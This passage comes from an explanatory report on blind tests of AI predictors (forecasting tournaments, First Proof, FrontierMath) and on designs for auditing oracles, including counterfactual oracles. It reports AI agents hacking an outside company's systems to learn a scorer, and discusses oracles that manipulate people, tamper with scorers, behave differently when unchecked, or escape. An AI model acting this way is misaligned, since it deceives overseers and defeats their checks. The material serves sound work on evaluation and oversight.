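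| CAFA, using its own experiments | The organisers | Partner laboratories | As long as the experiment takes | High per function, low per gene | Covers only a few functions |
| CACHE | The organisers choose the protein, teams the molecules | A central laboratory | 18–24 months for both rounds | About $500–600 per molecule, plus testing | Teams can choose familiar molecules, and tests can miss weak binders |

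## How blind tests of general AI systems have fared

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is trained on a large share of the public internet. If the answers to a test are online, they may be in its training data, and even its developer may not know whether they are. CAFA's approach of collecting predictions and then waiting for the answers suits language models well, because they can answer questions about almost any event that hasn't happened yet.

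### Forecasting tournaments

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about the future. The answers cannot leak because nobody knows them when the forecasts come in. To compare models with people, the researchers also gave a random 200 of the questions to expert forecasters and members of the public.

Forecasters give probabilities, so a single question can't show whether a forecast was good. A common measure is the Brier score,

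(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 percent. A forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 80 percent will score 0.22. But on any one question the second forecaster scores either 0.04 or 0.64, so luck matters far more than the ten-point error. It would take about 320 independent questions like this one for the difference to stand out from chance even half the time. If several questions depend on the same election, it would take more.

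In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity means "statistically indistinguishable". A test may fail to find a difference because none exists or because it has too few questions. Still, its writer had argued a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people, and he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the result.

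In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus launched its own comparison, FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026). It gives major models the same prompt and questions, and also holds tournaments for forecasting programs. At the time, the platform's selected professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and Metaculus projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. This is strong evidence that such systems can compete with people who forecast as a hobby or for a share of $5,000, but weaker evidence about how they compare with the professionals, whom Metaculus uses as a separate benchmark. Preseen came third in the spring cup and missed the top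 five in the summer one, so a single season's ranking shouldn't count for much. Telling the Future likens these results to exhibition matches.

It is also hard to tell how much of the human forecasters' score is their own work, because top forecasters already use AI to find information. A person who asks an AI model for its estimate and then adjusts it is like a CASP group that submits a public server's predicted structure with small changes.

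Some developers point to their profits instead. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but a market with many bettors will produce some enormous returns by luck. FutureSearch, the company behind the fifth-placed system, had made 6 percent on $100,000 since June, a much smaller return but one less likely to be a lucky outlier.

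The choice of questions has also drawn criticism. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) objects that few decisions depend on the professional chess ratings ForecastBench asks about or the podcast rankings Metaculus asks about. ForecastBench also takes questions from public prediction markets. A program could look up the market's current price and submit it, much as a CASP predictor could copy a template, so the results should include the market price as a baseline.

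Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Testing them also takes many more questions, because a question can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10 percent chance, an organiser has to ask about 1,000 questions to score 100.

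### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof in February 2026 to test whether AI systems can do research mathematics on their own. Each of the ten questions came from the research of one of the organisers, who had solved it in roughly five pages and had never published the solution or presented it in a talk. The organisers published the questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) and posted the solutions in encrypted form, then released them unencrypted about a week later.

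The organisers had tried many of the questions on commercial models first, to make sure that the systems could understand them and didn't find an existing answer. They switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. For the next round they used a service that keeps no conversations, so they had to leave out the strongest OpenAI model, which wasn't available on those terms.

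Nobody supervised the entrants in February, and there was no grading scheme. OpenAI estimated in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had believed a sixth was correct until it read the official commentary. It also acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, had asked the model to expand parts of proofs after expert feedback, and had picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The model was still in training and improved during the week. OpenAI called the process less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

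In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the AI entrants together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The garbage matters as much as the successes to a mathematician who has no solution to compare against.

### Why a proof is harder to judge than a structure

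CASP can score a predicted structure by computer because the structure determined in the laboratory is the answer. In First Proof, the sealed solution mainly shows that the problem can be solved. A correct proof may look nothing like that solution, so an expert has to check whether each step follows from the ones before.

On one problem in the second round, a grader who only compared answers with the sealed solution would have marked correct work wrong. The problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. Nobody knows the full answer. The mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. An AI system called ProofCouncil did not find their argument but proved the inequality for two other infinite families of values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It also showed that the inequality fails above 1/3,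 except at 1/2 and 1. The referees judged the work correct and new.

Partial credit also works differently. A protein model with 95 of 100 amino acids in the right place is very good, but a proof with one false step in 20 may prove nothing, and the false step is often the hardest one. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quickly deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, it cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere. The whole argument depended on this technical distinction, and the referees noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

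A proof that stands up to checking is correct even if it was leaked, which makes proofs easier to test than structure predictions in one respect. A leaked structure prediction looks exactly like one made blind, and nobody can confirm either without the experiment. Leakage would still make First Proof's scores misleading.

### Running the test properly

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted four systems, all based on models that the public could use. Three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. Each system received ten new problems on a fresh rented computer and had 24 hours to answer without human help.

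Thirty experts then graded 39 solutions, which carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide their origin. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked whether the referee, without seeing the correction, would trust a competent mathematician to fix the problem.

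Despite the blinding, referees could still have a personal interest in the problems they judged. Richard Schwartz had set a problem closely related to a theorem he had already published, and he was evidently also one of the referees for that problem. An author might prefer proofs that resemble his own, but Schwartz was also well placed to notice that several solutions borrowed from his paper, including its labels, without giving him credit.

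The third round took place in October 2026 with ten new problems and five systems. The table counts the problems each system solved.

| Round | System | Main model behind it | Solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | used directly | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
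| October | GPT-6 Astra | used directly | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each solved two more problems than before. That would put ProofCouncil at seven in June. The June report lists six solved problems, plus one on which ProofCouncil returned nothing because OpenAI's service failed. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* accordingly gave the best system "six or seven".

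The improvement is probably real, but ten problems are too few to measure it well. By the formula used earlier for CASP's immune complexes, seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between 40 and 89 percent, and nine with one between 60 and 98 percent. The October problems may also have been easier. The organisers could have checked this by running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on them as a baseline, which should have been cheap, since its whole June run cost $117.

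A harness can help a good deal, but it adds to the cost. ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. But MerLean used the same OpenAI model and solved fewer problems than the model did by itself.

### Paying systems to stay silent

The October round introduced negative marks for wrong proofs. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a missing answer scored zero, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Suppose a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with probability p of being right can then expect

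p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points from submitting, so it should stay silent whenever p is below one half. CASP16's assessors did the opposite on single proteins, where they penalised skipped targets. Both rules make sense. CASP wanted to compare methods on the same targets, whereas a mathematician who has to read the proofs would rather receive nothing than ten confident pages with a hidden mistake.

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. The answers Siege did give were no more reliable than Astra's, although five are too few to say much about how well Siege judges its own work.

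Checking the solutions remains the bottleneck. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings of the second round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The referees of one June submission spent a long time trying to decide whether a "fact" the system had cited was true. They concluded that it probably was, but that proving it would take substantial work.

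The developers of the program Ansatz tried it on the October problems, using pages from the published report, and had a second language model grade its results against the published answers. They state that these grades are "not proof reviews". Their test was also retrospective, because the solutions were public by then, although the same ten problems had been a blind test less than two weeks before.

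First Proof has a milder version of CASP's funding problem. It accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had systems in the October round. In June the organisers spent company donations on creating problems and paying referees, but none on their own board. They publish the problems, solutions, referee reports and logs, so a sceptical mathematician can regrade any proof.

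### Experiments that nobody has published

Researchers have also asked language models to predict the results of experiments. The two best-known studies date from 2024, so they provide little evidence about current models, but they show how a test's design affects what it can prove.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. But the researchers had the answers while they ran the test, so readers have to trust that they didn't adjust their prompts to fit. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted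 effects were the right size, and the same limitation applies to the confidence estimates in CASP.

The second study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, asked models and neuroscientists to tell a paper's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were right 81 percent of the time on average and the experts 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. The papers were already public, but the researchers checked for memorisation and found no sign of it. A model might also recognise the original because the altered text reads slightly less naturally. A laboratory could rule out both explanations by collecting predictions before running the experiment.

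### Secret questions and their errors

First Proof's questions can be used only once. A typical mathematician may come up with only a few suitable ones a year, so many benchmarks keep one set of questions secret and use it repeatedly. FrontierMath, a large example, consists of several hundred difficult mathematics problems held by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. A computer compares this with the answer on file, so no referee is needed, but nobody checks the reasoning.

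In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of an original 350.

Errors on this scale can make scores hard to interpret. If the answer on file had been wrong for all 147 of those problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent. The actual effect was probably smaller, since some of the errors may have been in the wording, but anyone who trusted the old scores could have mistaken faults in the test for limits of the models.

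Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. Thousands of mathematicians could have checked a public set, but outsiders could see only a dozen of these problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch discloses this, but OpenAI still holds some of the questions used to compare its models with its rivals' models.

Using AI to find the errors carries a risk also seen in crystallography. Reviewers who focus on problems where models disagree with the recorded answer will tend to miss those where both are wrong in the same way. Epoch's human review reduces this risk, but checking a random sample of the unflagged problems would show how much of it remains.

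If a model gives the same wrong answer as the answer file, and the mistake is one it would be unlikely to make independently, it has probably seen the file. An organiser who finds errors in the file should therefore compare them with old submissions before discarding them.

Publishing the questions has the opposite drawback, because models can then be trained on them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of public problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit which found that some of these problems had been in models' training data. CASP and First Proof avoid both problems by keeping the answers secret until the deadline and publishing everything afterwards, but they need new questions every time.

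None of these designs is secure against an answerer that can act on its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents being tested had broken into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. CASP relies on predictors not to attack the test. First Proof's June procedure largely did too, as it restricted incoming connections to the test computers but let the systems reach the internet to call their models and fetch papers.

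## How to apply the design to an oracle's answers, and where it stops working

CASP's separation of jobs is easier to enforce on an oracle that can only answer questions than on an agent that can act on its own, because the oracle has fewer ways to attack the test. The test also has a different purpose. CASP ranks many predictors on about 100 targets, while a user with one oracle and 1,000 answers needs to know how many of those answers are wrong. She wouldn't need the oracle if she could check them all, but she can have somebody check a few chosen at random.

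### A protocol

1. State the question precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether an answer is right. Write down the scoring rule, who will find the truth, by what method and by what date.
2. Record the oracle's answer, the probability it gives of being right, and the version of the program.
3. Seal the answer. One way is to publish a hash, a short string calculated from the answer that can't be turned back into it. Anyone could guess a bare "yes" by hashing both "yes" and "no", so add a long random string to the answer first.
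4. Draw lots to choose which answers to check, using something that neither the user nor the developer controls, such as dice thrown in public.
5. Give the user the answers that the draw did not pick. Keep the others sealed.
6. Have an independent party find the truth for the picked questions without seeing the oracle's answers or consulting the oracle.
7. Open the sealed answers, score them by the rule from step 1, and publish the results. Include the questions that the independent party could not settle, because these are probably harder than the rest.

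The 50 questions that count should be drawn after the oracle has answered all 1,000. A developer who knew which ones would count could spend more computing time on them or ask an expert to correct the answers, and the score would then be no evidence of how good the other 950 answers are. A secret list drawn beforehand would also work, but it could leak before the answers were in.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about training in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If people might check any answer, and the program can't predict which ones they will, it can't behave noticeably differently on the checked answers. Christiano thinks most ordinary systems don't need such strict randomness, but he values it because it would still work with a very capable program.

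### What 50 checks can show

Suppose the draw picks 50 of the 1,000 answers and two of them are wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 4 percent. The Wilson formula, used earlier for CASP's immune complexes, gives a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 13 percent, so about 11 to 135 of the 1,000 answers could be wrong.

If all the checked answers are right, there is a simpler rule. An oracle with error rate p gets n random questions right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly

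p = 3/n.

If the user finds no errors in 50 checks, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 6 percent. She needs 300 checks without an error to lower that limit to 1 percent, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent. If each check cost $500, about what a CACHE team spends per molecule, 300 checks would cost $150,000.

These figures apply to the 1,000 answers in the draw. Because the draw is random, they hold even if the errors are related, as when 40 answers rest on the same false premise. Applying them to next month's questions also requires assuming that those questions will be similar and the program unchanged.

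The checker also has to be right. If the oracle's true error rate is 2 percent and the checker wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct answers, the measured error rate will be about 4 percent. The faults in FrontierMath's answer file show that this is a realistic risk. A second checker can review every apparent error, but should also recheck some of the answers that passed.

An error rate counts all mistakes equally. If one of the 1,000 answers would cause a disaster, 50 random checks have a 5 percent chance of including it. If there are ten such answers, the chance of including at least one is only about 40 percent. The user should therefore check every high-stakes answer and randomly sample the rest.

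The same checks can test the oracle's stated confidence, but only roughly. An oracle that claimed 99 percent confidence in each of the 50 answers should average about 0.5 errors. Two errors are only weak evidence against that claim, because an oracle whose claim was accurate would make two or more about 9 percent of the time.

### Answers that change the outcome

A protein folds the same way whatever a program predicts. But if a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where making a prediction can change reality. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), the property website Zillow's price predictions directly affect what houses sell for.

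Scoring such predictions for accuracy can reward harmful answers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast as

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability,

where α runs from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete influence. Suppose a bank has a 30 percent chance of surviving the year and α is 0.5. An oracle that answers 30 percent leaves the chance unchanged and gets an average Brier score of 0.21. An oracle that answers 0 percent lowers the chance to 15 percent and gets a better score of 0.15. The answer with the best score is wrong about the bank's chances both before and after the forecast, and it halves them.

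A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low. In a simplified version, the government acts whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 50 percent, and acting always works. Infections are then low after any forecast above 50 percent and high after any other, so no forecast can be right.

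Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can change what people do and make the forecast wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a program can nearly always learn to make calibrated forecasts even when they affect the outcome, though it may have to vary them at random. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events rated at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time.

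But calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, the forecast itself shifts the event's probability. The event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or below, and one point less likely if it is higher. A program that switches randomly between 50 percent and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. If it had forecast 0 percent instead, the event would have happened only 1 percent of the time.

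A forecast can look more accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give dying cancer patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for the patients a program predicts will live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so withholding it hastens the early deaths that the program predicted.

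Suppose that, with treatment, 70 percent of patients with slow tumours and 40 percent of those with fast ones survive for six months. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast tumours drops to 20 percent. The program now separates the two groups better than before, and an auditor who looked only at that separation would report a success.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed scoring an answer only if nobody has read it, which removes the reward for changing the outcome. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping from its computer, and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to let it out.

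After the oracle has answered, a random event decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the truth and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, one whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. An example is −(F − o)².

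The oracle can earn a reward only after an erasure, when nobody has read o, so F can't depend on it. The answer with the highest expected reward is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read. In the bank example, an answer of 0 percent would now get an average Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 for an honest answer of 30 percent.

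*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects. The state of the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

The protocol above does nearly the same thing, because the answers picked for checking stay sealed until the truth is known. Checking 5 percent of answers is like an erasure chance of 5 percent. The remaining difference is that the protocol opens the sealed answers at the end. If an oracle might be manipulative, publishing only the scores would be safer.

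Armstrong and O'Rourke tried their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If people saw a company's prediction, its profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the published prediction was 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

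The network's error fell to zero on the unread predictions but not on the published ones. The design should produce this result, since it trains the network to predict what would happen if no one read its answer. An oracle scored on published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

People may need an answer that becomes wrong when they act on it. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70 percent. Extra care would reduce one type of patient's risk from 90 percent to 20 percent. A program that maximises its accuracy predicts exactly 70 percent for these patients, so the unit withholds extra care, 90 percent of them die, and the Brier score averages 0.13. A prediction of 71 percent would save most of them but average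 a worse score of 0.42.

A counterfactual oracle would answer 90 percent, which is the risk if nobody reads the prediction. The unit would read it and provide the extra care, reducing the risk to 20 percent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

However, erasing predictions can lead to deaths. Suppose the unit treats 1,000 such patients and the system erases 5 percent of the predictions. The doctors get no warning for 50 patients, and about 45 of them die instead of ten. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the oracle uses for planning, so no patient would have to go without a prediction. But no real unread answer would be scored, and the doctors would have to trust the oracle's model of a world without its answers.

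### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

The design assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer. Commenting on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post that explains the idea in terms of machine learning, Alex Turner objects that the scorer is a physical machine, and that making it hard to hack runs into the same problems as confining the oracle, since the operators would still be running a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you".

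The post replies that a scorer can be very simple. It stores the answer where nobody can see it, waits until somebody has independently recorded the truth, and calculates the distance between the two. Such a scorer gives the oracle much less to attack than a human reader does. But whether that is little enough depends on how capable the oracle is, and nobody has tested the design against a system of the kind Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

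Learning would also be slow. If each answer had a 5 percent chance of being erased, an oracle that needed 500 scored answers to learn a task would have to answer about 10,000 questions. Participants in another forum discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, suggest training the oracle on past data first and using the erasures only to keep it up to date. They also warn that giving zero reward for every answer people read could teach a program the wrong lesson, so it would be better to leave those answers out of training.

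Oracles can undo each other's safeguards. Suppose two investment firms each run an oracle with its own random draw. When the first firm erases an answer, the second firm's oracle may still be moving the market, so the first oracle would learn to predict a world affected by the second one's answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask another oracle a question whose answer was erased. The firms could share one random draw, but rivals would have to agree to it.

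The most serious doubt is whether training would produce an oracle that maximises only its reward on the current question, as the argument requires. An oracle that also pursued rewards on later questions could benefit from an answer that persuaded people to give it more influence, even if that answer earned nothing. Some participants in the forum discussions expect the usual training methods to remove such behaviour, because it doesn't improve the score on the current question. Others think that programs with longer-term aims may be simpler, and that training may produce them first.

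*Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual oracles can be much safer, but only to the degree that they ignore the consequences of their predictions. It also concludes that nobody currently knows how to ensure that a trained oracle ignores them completely. The design therefore removes one reward for manipulation but doesn't guarantee that a trained oracle won't manipulate anyone.

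### Two hundred million unchecked models

Users of the AlphaFold database extended their trust from checked answers to unchecked ones. DeepMind opened the database in 2021 with 360,000 predicted structures, and by 2022 it had 214 million. CASP14 had scored AlphaFold 2 on fewer than 100 proteins and parts of proteins, which is less than one for every two million structures. Those targets were not a random sample of the database, so the 3/n rule does not apply. Users relied on both the blind test and pLDDT, the program's own confidence score.

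*AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) summarises how the predictions later compared with experiments. All three authors work for Google DeepMind and have an interest in a good result, but other researchers made the measurements they report.

Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold's models on 215 recent crystal structures that laboratories had solved by measuring the phases experimentally. The laboratories had probably tried molecular replacement with known structures first and failed. With AlphaFold's models, molecular replacement worked for 208 of the structures, and an automated procedure then produced a good structure for 87 percent of all 215.

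A further study of the same 215 structures compared the predicted backbones with the experimental ones:

| Part of the comparison | Median difference |
|---|---|
| All AlphaFold predictions | 1.0 Å |
| Regions with pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å |
| Regions with pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å |
| Same protein, crystallised in a different form | 0.6 Å |

AlphaFold's predictions differed from the experimental structure about as much as two crystal forms of one protein differ from each other where its confidence scores were highest, but were often badly wrong where the scores were low. The predictions were less accurate for side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone. About 7 percent of the predicted side chains were incompatible with the X-ray data, compared with 2 percent of those in the other crystal form. Such errors matter to a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket in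 the protein.

These 215 proteins all form crystals, which many proteins don't. The failure rate of seven in 215 has a fairly narrow interval of about 2 to 7 percent, but it applies to proteins like these, not the whole database.

Cross-linking, which chemically joins nearby amino acids, can test models of proteins that nobody has crystallised. One study used it inside human cells on proteins without any experimental structure, and the high-confidence AlphaFold models agreed with 92 percent of the links within a protein. The figure for experimental structures was between 89 and 99 percent. In another study, of 100 proteins from a single-celled organism, the models agreed with 86 percent of the links, and the conflicts were mostly in low-confidence regions or between separate parts of a protein. This is the most direct evidence about the unchecked models, but a link tests only the distance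 between two points, so a model can agree with every link and still be wrong in detail.

Researchers measured how well AlphaFold's models and the published NMR structures of 904 human proteins fitted the NMR data. AlphaFold's model fitted the data significantly better for 30 percent of the proteins, and the published structure did for 2 percent. This suggests that the poorer agreement with NMR structures in CASP is sometimes due to the structures themselves.

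The extension mostly held up, as long as users paid attention to the confidence scores. The scores also show where not to rely on a prediction. Rosignoli, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, report that experimental structures covered 10 percent of the human proteome (the full set of human proteins), and AlphaFold's models with a confidence score (pLDDT) above 70 raised this to 58 percent. For the other 42 percent, users still have no model they should trust. The researchers who compared the 215 structures called the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

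This precedent was an easier case than a general oracle would be. The database came from a fixed program, and its predictions could not change the proteins. The unchecked proteins had also evolved in the same way as the checked ones, and many were related to them. If an oracle is reliable on chemistry, its chemistry answers may still have no such connection to its answers about next year's economy, and its confidence scores may mean different things in the two fields.

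### Where the design stops working

Nobody can check the answers to some questions, such as whether the First World War would have broken out if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived. Suppose 300 of the user's 1,000 questions are like this. The draw can cover only the other 700. If 50 checks find no errors, at most about 6 percent of those 700 answers are wrong, or 42. But all 300 uncheckable answers could also be wrong, so the limit for the whole set is 342 out of 1,000, or 34 percent.

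The oracle may not be equally reliable on checkable and uncheckable questions. An oracle that answered differently when it could tell that a check was impossible would still pass every audit. Drawing lots after it has answered keeps it from knowing which checkable questions will be audited, but it could still tell which questions are checkable.

The user can make it harder for the oracle to recognise which questions she can check. She can mix in questions that look uncheckable but have answers in an unpublished archive. She can also test a consequence of an answer, as crystallographers do when they test a model against X-ray data, or have experts go through the steps of an argument. If the oracle does well on these checks, that is evidence that it doesn't behave differently on uncheckable questions, but it doesn't set a limit on the oracle's error on them.

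Even when its answers can be checked, an oracle could answer honestly until one false answer was worth more to it than all its past and future scores. A user who checks a random 5 percent of answers has a 95 percent chance of missing that one. Checking every high-stakes answer before acting on it would help, but only when she can learn the truth in time.

Often the outcome isn't known in time to test an answer. An answer about the global temperature in 2100 can't be scored soon enough to help anyone decide what to do about emissions today, and the oracle will be obsolete by then. The usual alternative is to test shorter forecasts, for example by asking about each of the next five years and checking whether the oracle improves on a simple baseline. People also have less time to react to a short forecast, so it is less likely to change its own outcome. But good short forecasts are only weak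 evidence that long ones will be good, because a small error in each year's warming can be undetectable after five years and large after 75.

One-off questions have a different problem, since a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. A user can score a forecast about a treaty along with 200 others on different subjects, as forecasting tournaments do, and learn how good the oracle's probabilities are on average. Using that average to judge the treaty forecast is reasonable, because there have been many treaties. It is much less convincing for an event unlike anything in the sample, such as the first use of a new technology.

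### Advice

Advice is hard to test because people see only the outcome of the option they choose. A natural solution is to ask for conditional answers. In the Covid example, the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts solve the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action named in the condition. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home without a government order, it could still change the outcome it predicts.

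Conditional answers give the oracle a new way to influence the decision, however. Hudson explains it with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which works as follows for two treatments. Treatment A cures 50 percent of patients and B cures 25 percent. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. If it answers honestly, the doctor chooses A and the average score is

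0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If it falsely says that A cures only 20 percent, the doctor chooses B, and the average score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The false answer scores better because B's results are easier to predict, and nobody finds out it is false because nobody takes A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

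One remedy is to choose at random some of the time, so that every option has a chance of being tested. Clinical trials do this when doctors don't know which treatment is better. But a doctor who has good reason to prefer one treatment can't ethically give patients another just to test an oracle's answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar comparison for research funding. The funder pays for the project the oracle recommends and for another picked at random from the same list, then scores the oracle on how much better its choice turned out. A single pair would show little, so the funder would have to repeat this many times.

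Hudson's own solution is to have two oracles compete, with each scored on its accuracy minus its rival's. An oracle no longer gains by steering the doctor towards the more predictable treatment, because that makes its rival's task easier too. Hudson proves that the decision-maker can then find the best option, and experiments in a simple simulated setting support the result. The proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities. Two oracles that learned from the same data might make the same mistakes, and the competition would not reveal them.

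### Six questions

The design fits a question better if someone can soon find the true answer without the oracle's help, and if the oracle's response doesn't affect that answer. Rewording a question sometimes improves the fit. For example, nobody can look up the answer to "Which drug should this patient take?", but a trial can answer "What share of patients like this one survive a year on drug A?"

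| Question | Does the design fit? | Why, and what to do |
|---|---|---|
| What is the structure of this protein? | Yes | A laboratory can determine it, and the answer can't change it. |
| Which of these 1,000 molecules bind to this protein? | Yes, at a cost | Test a random sample in the laboratory, with more than one kind of experiment. |
| What will this company's profit be next year? | Yes, if the checked answers stay sealed | Investors may react to a published answer, so the audit applies only to unread ones. |
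| Which of two drugs should this patient take? | Partly | Nobody sees the result of the drug not taken. Use a randomised trial. |
| How warm will the world be in 2100? | Barely | The truth comes too late. Short-term forecasts are weak evidence. |
| Would the First World War have happened if the archduke had survived? | No | Nobody can find out. Historians can only judge the reasoning. |
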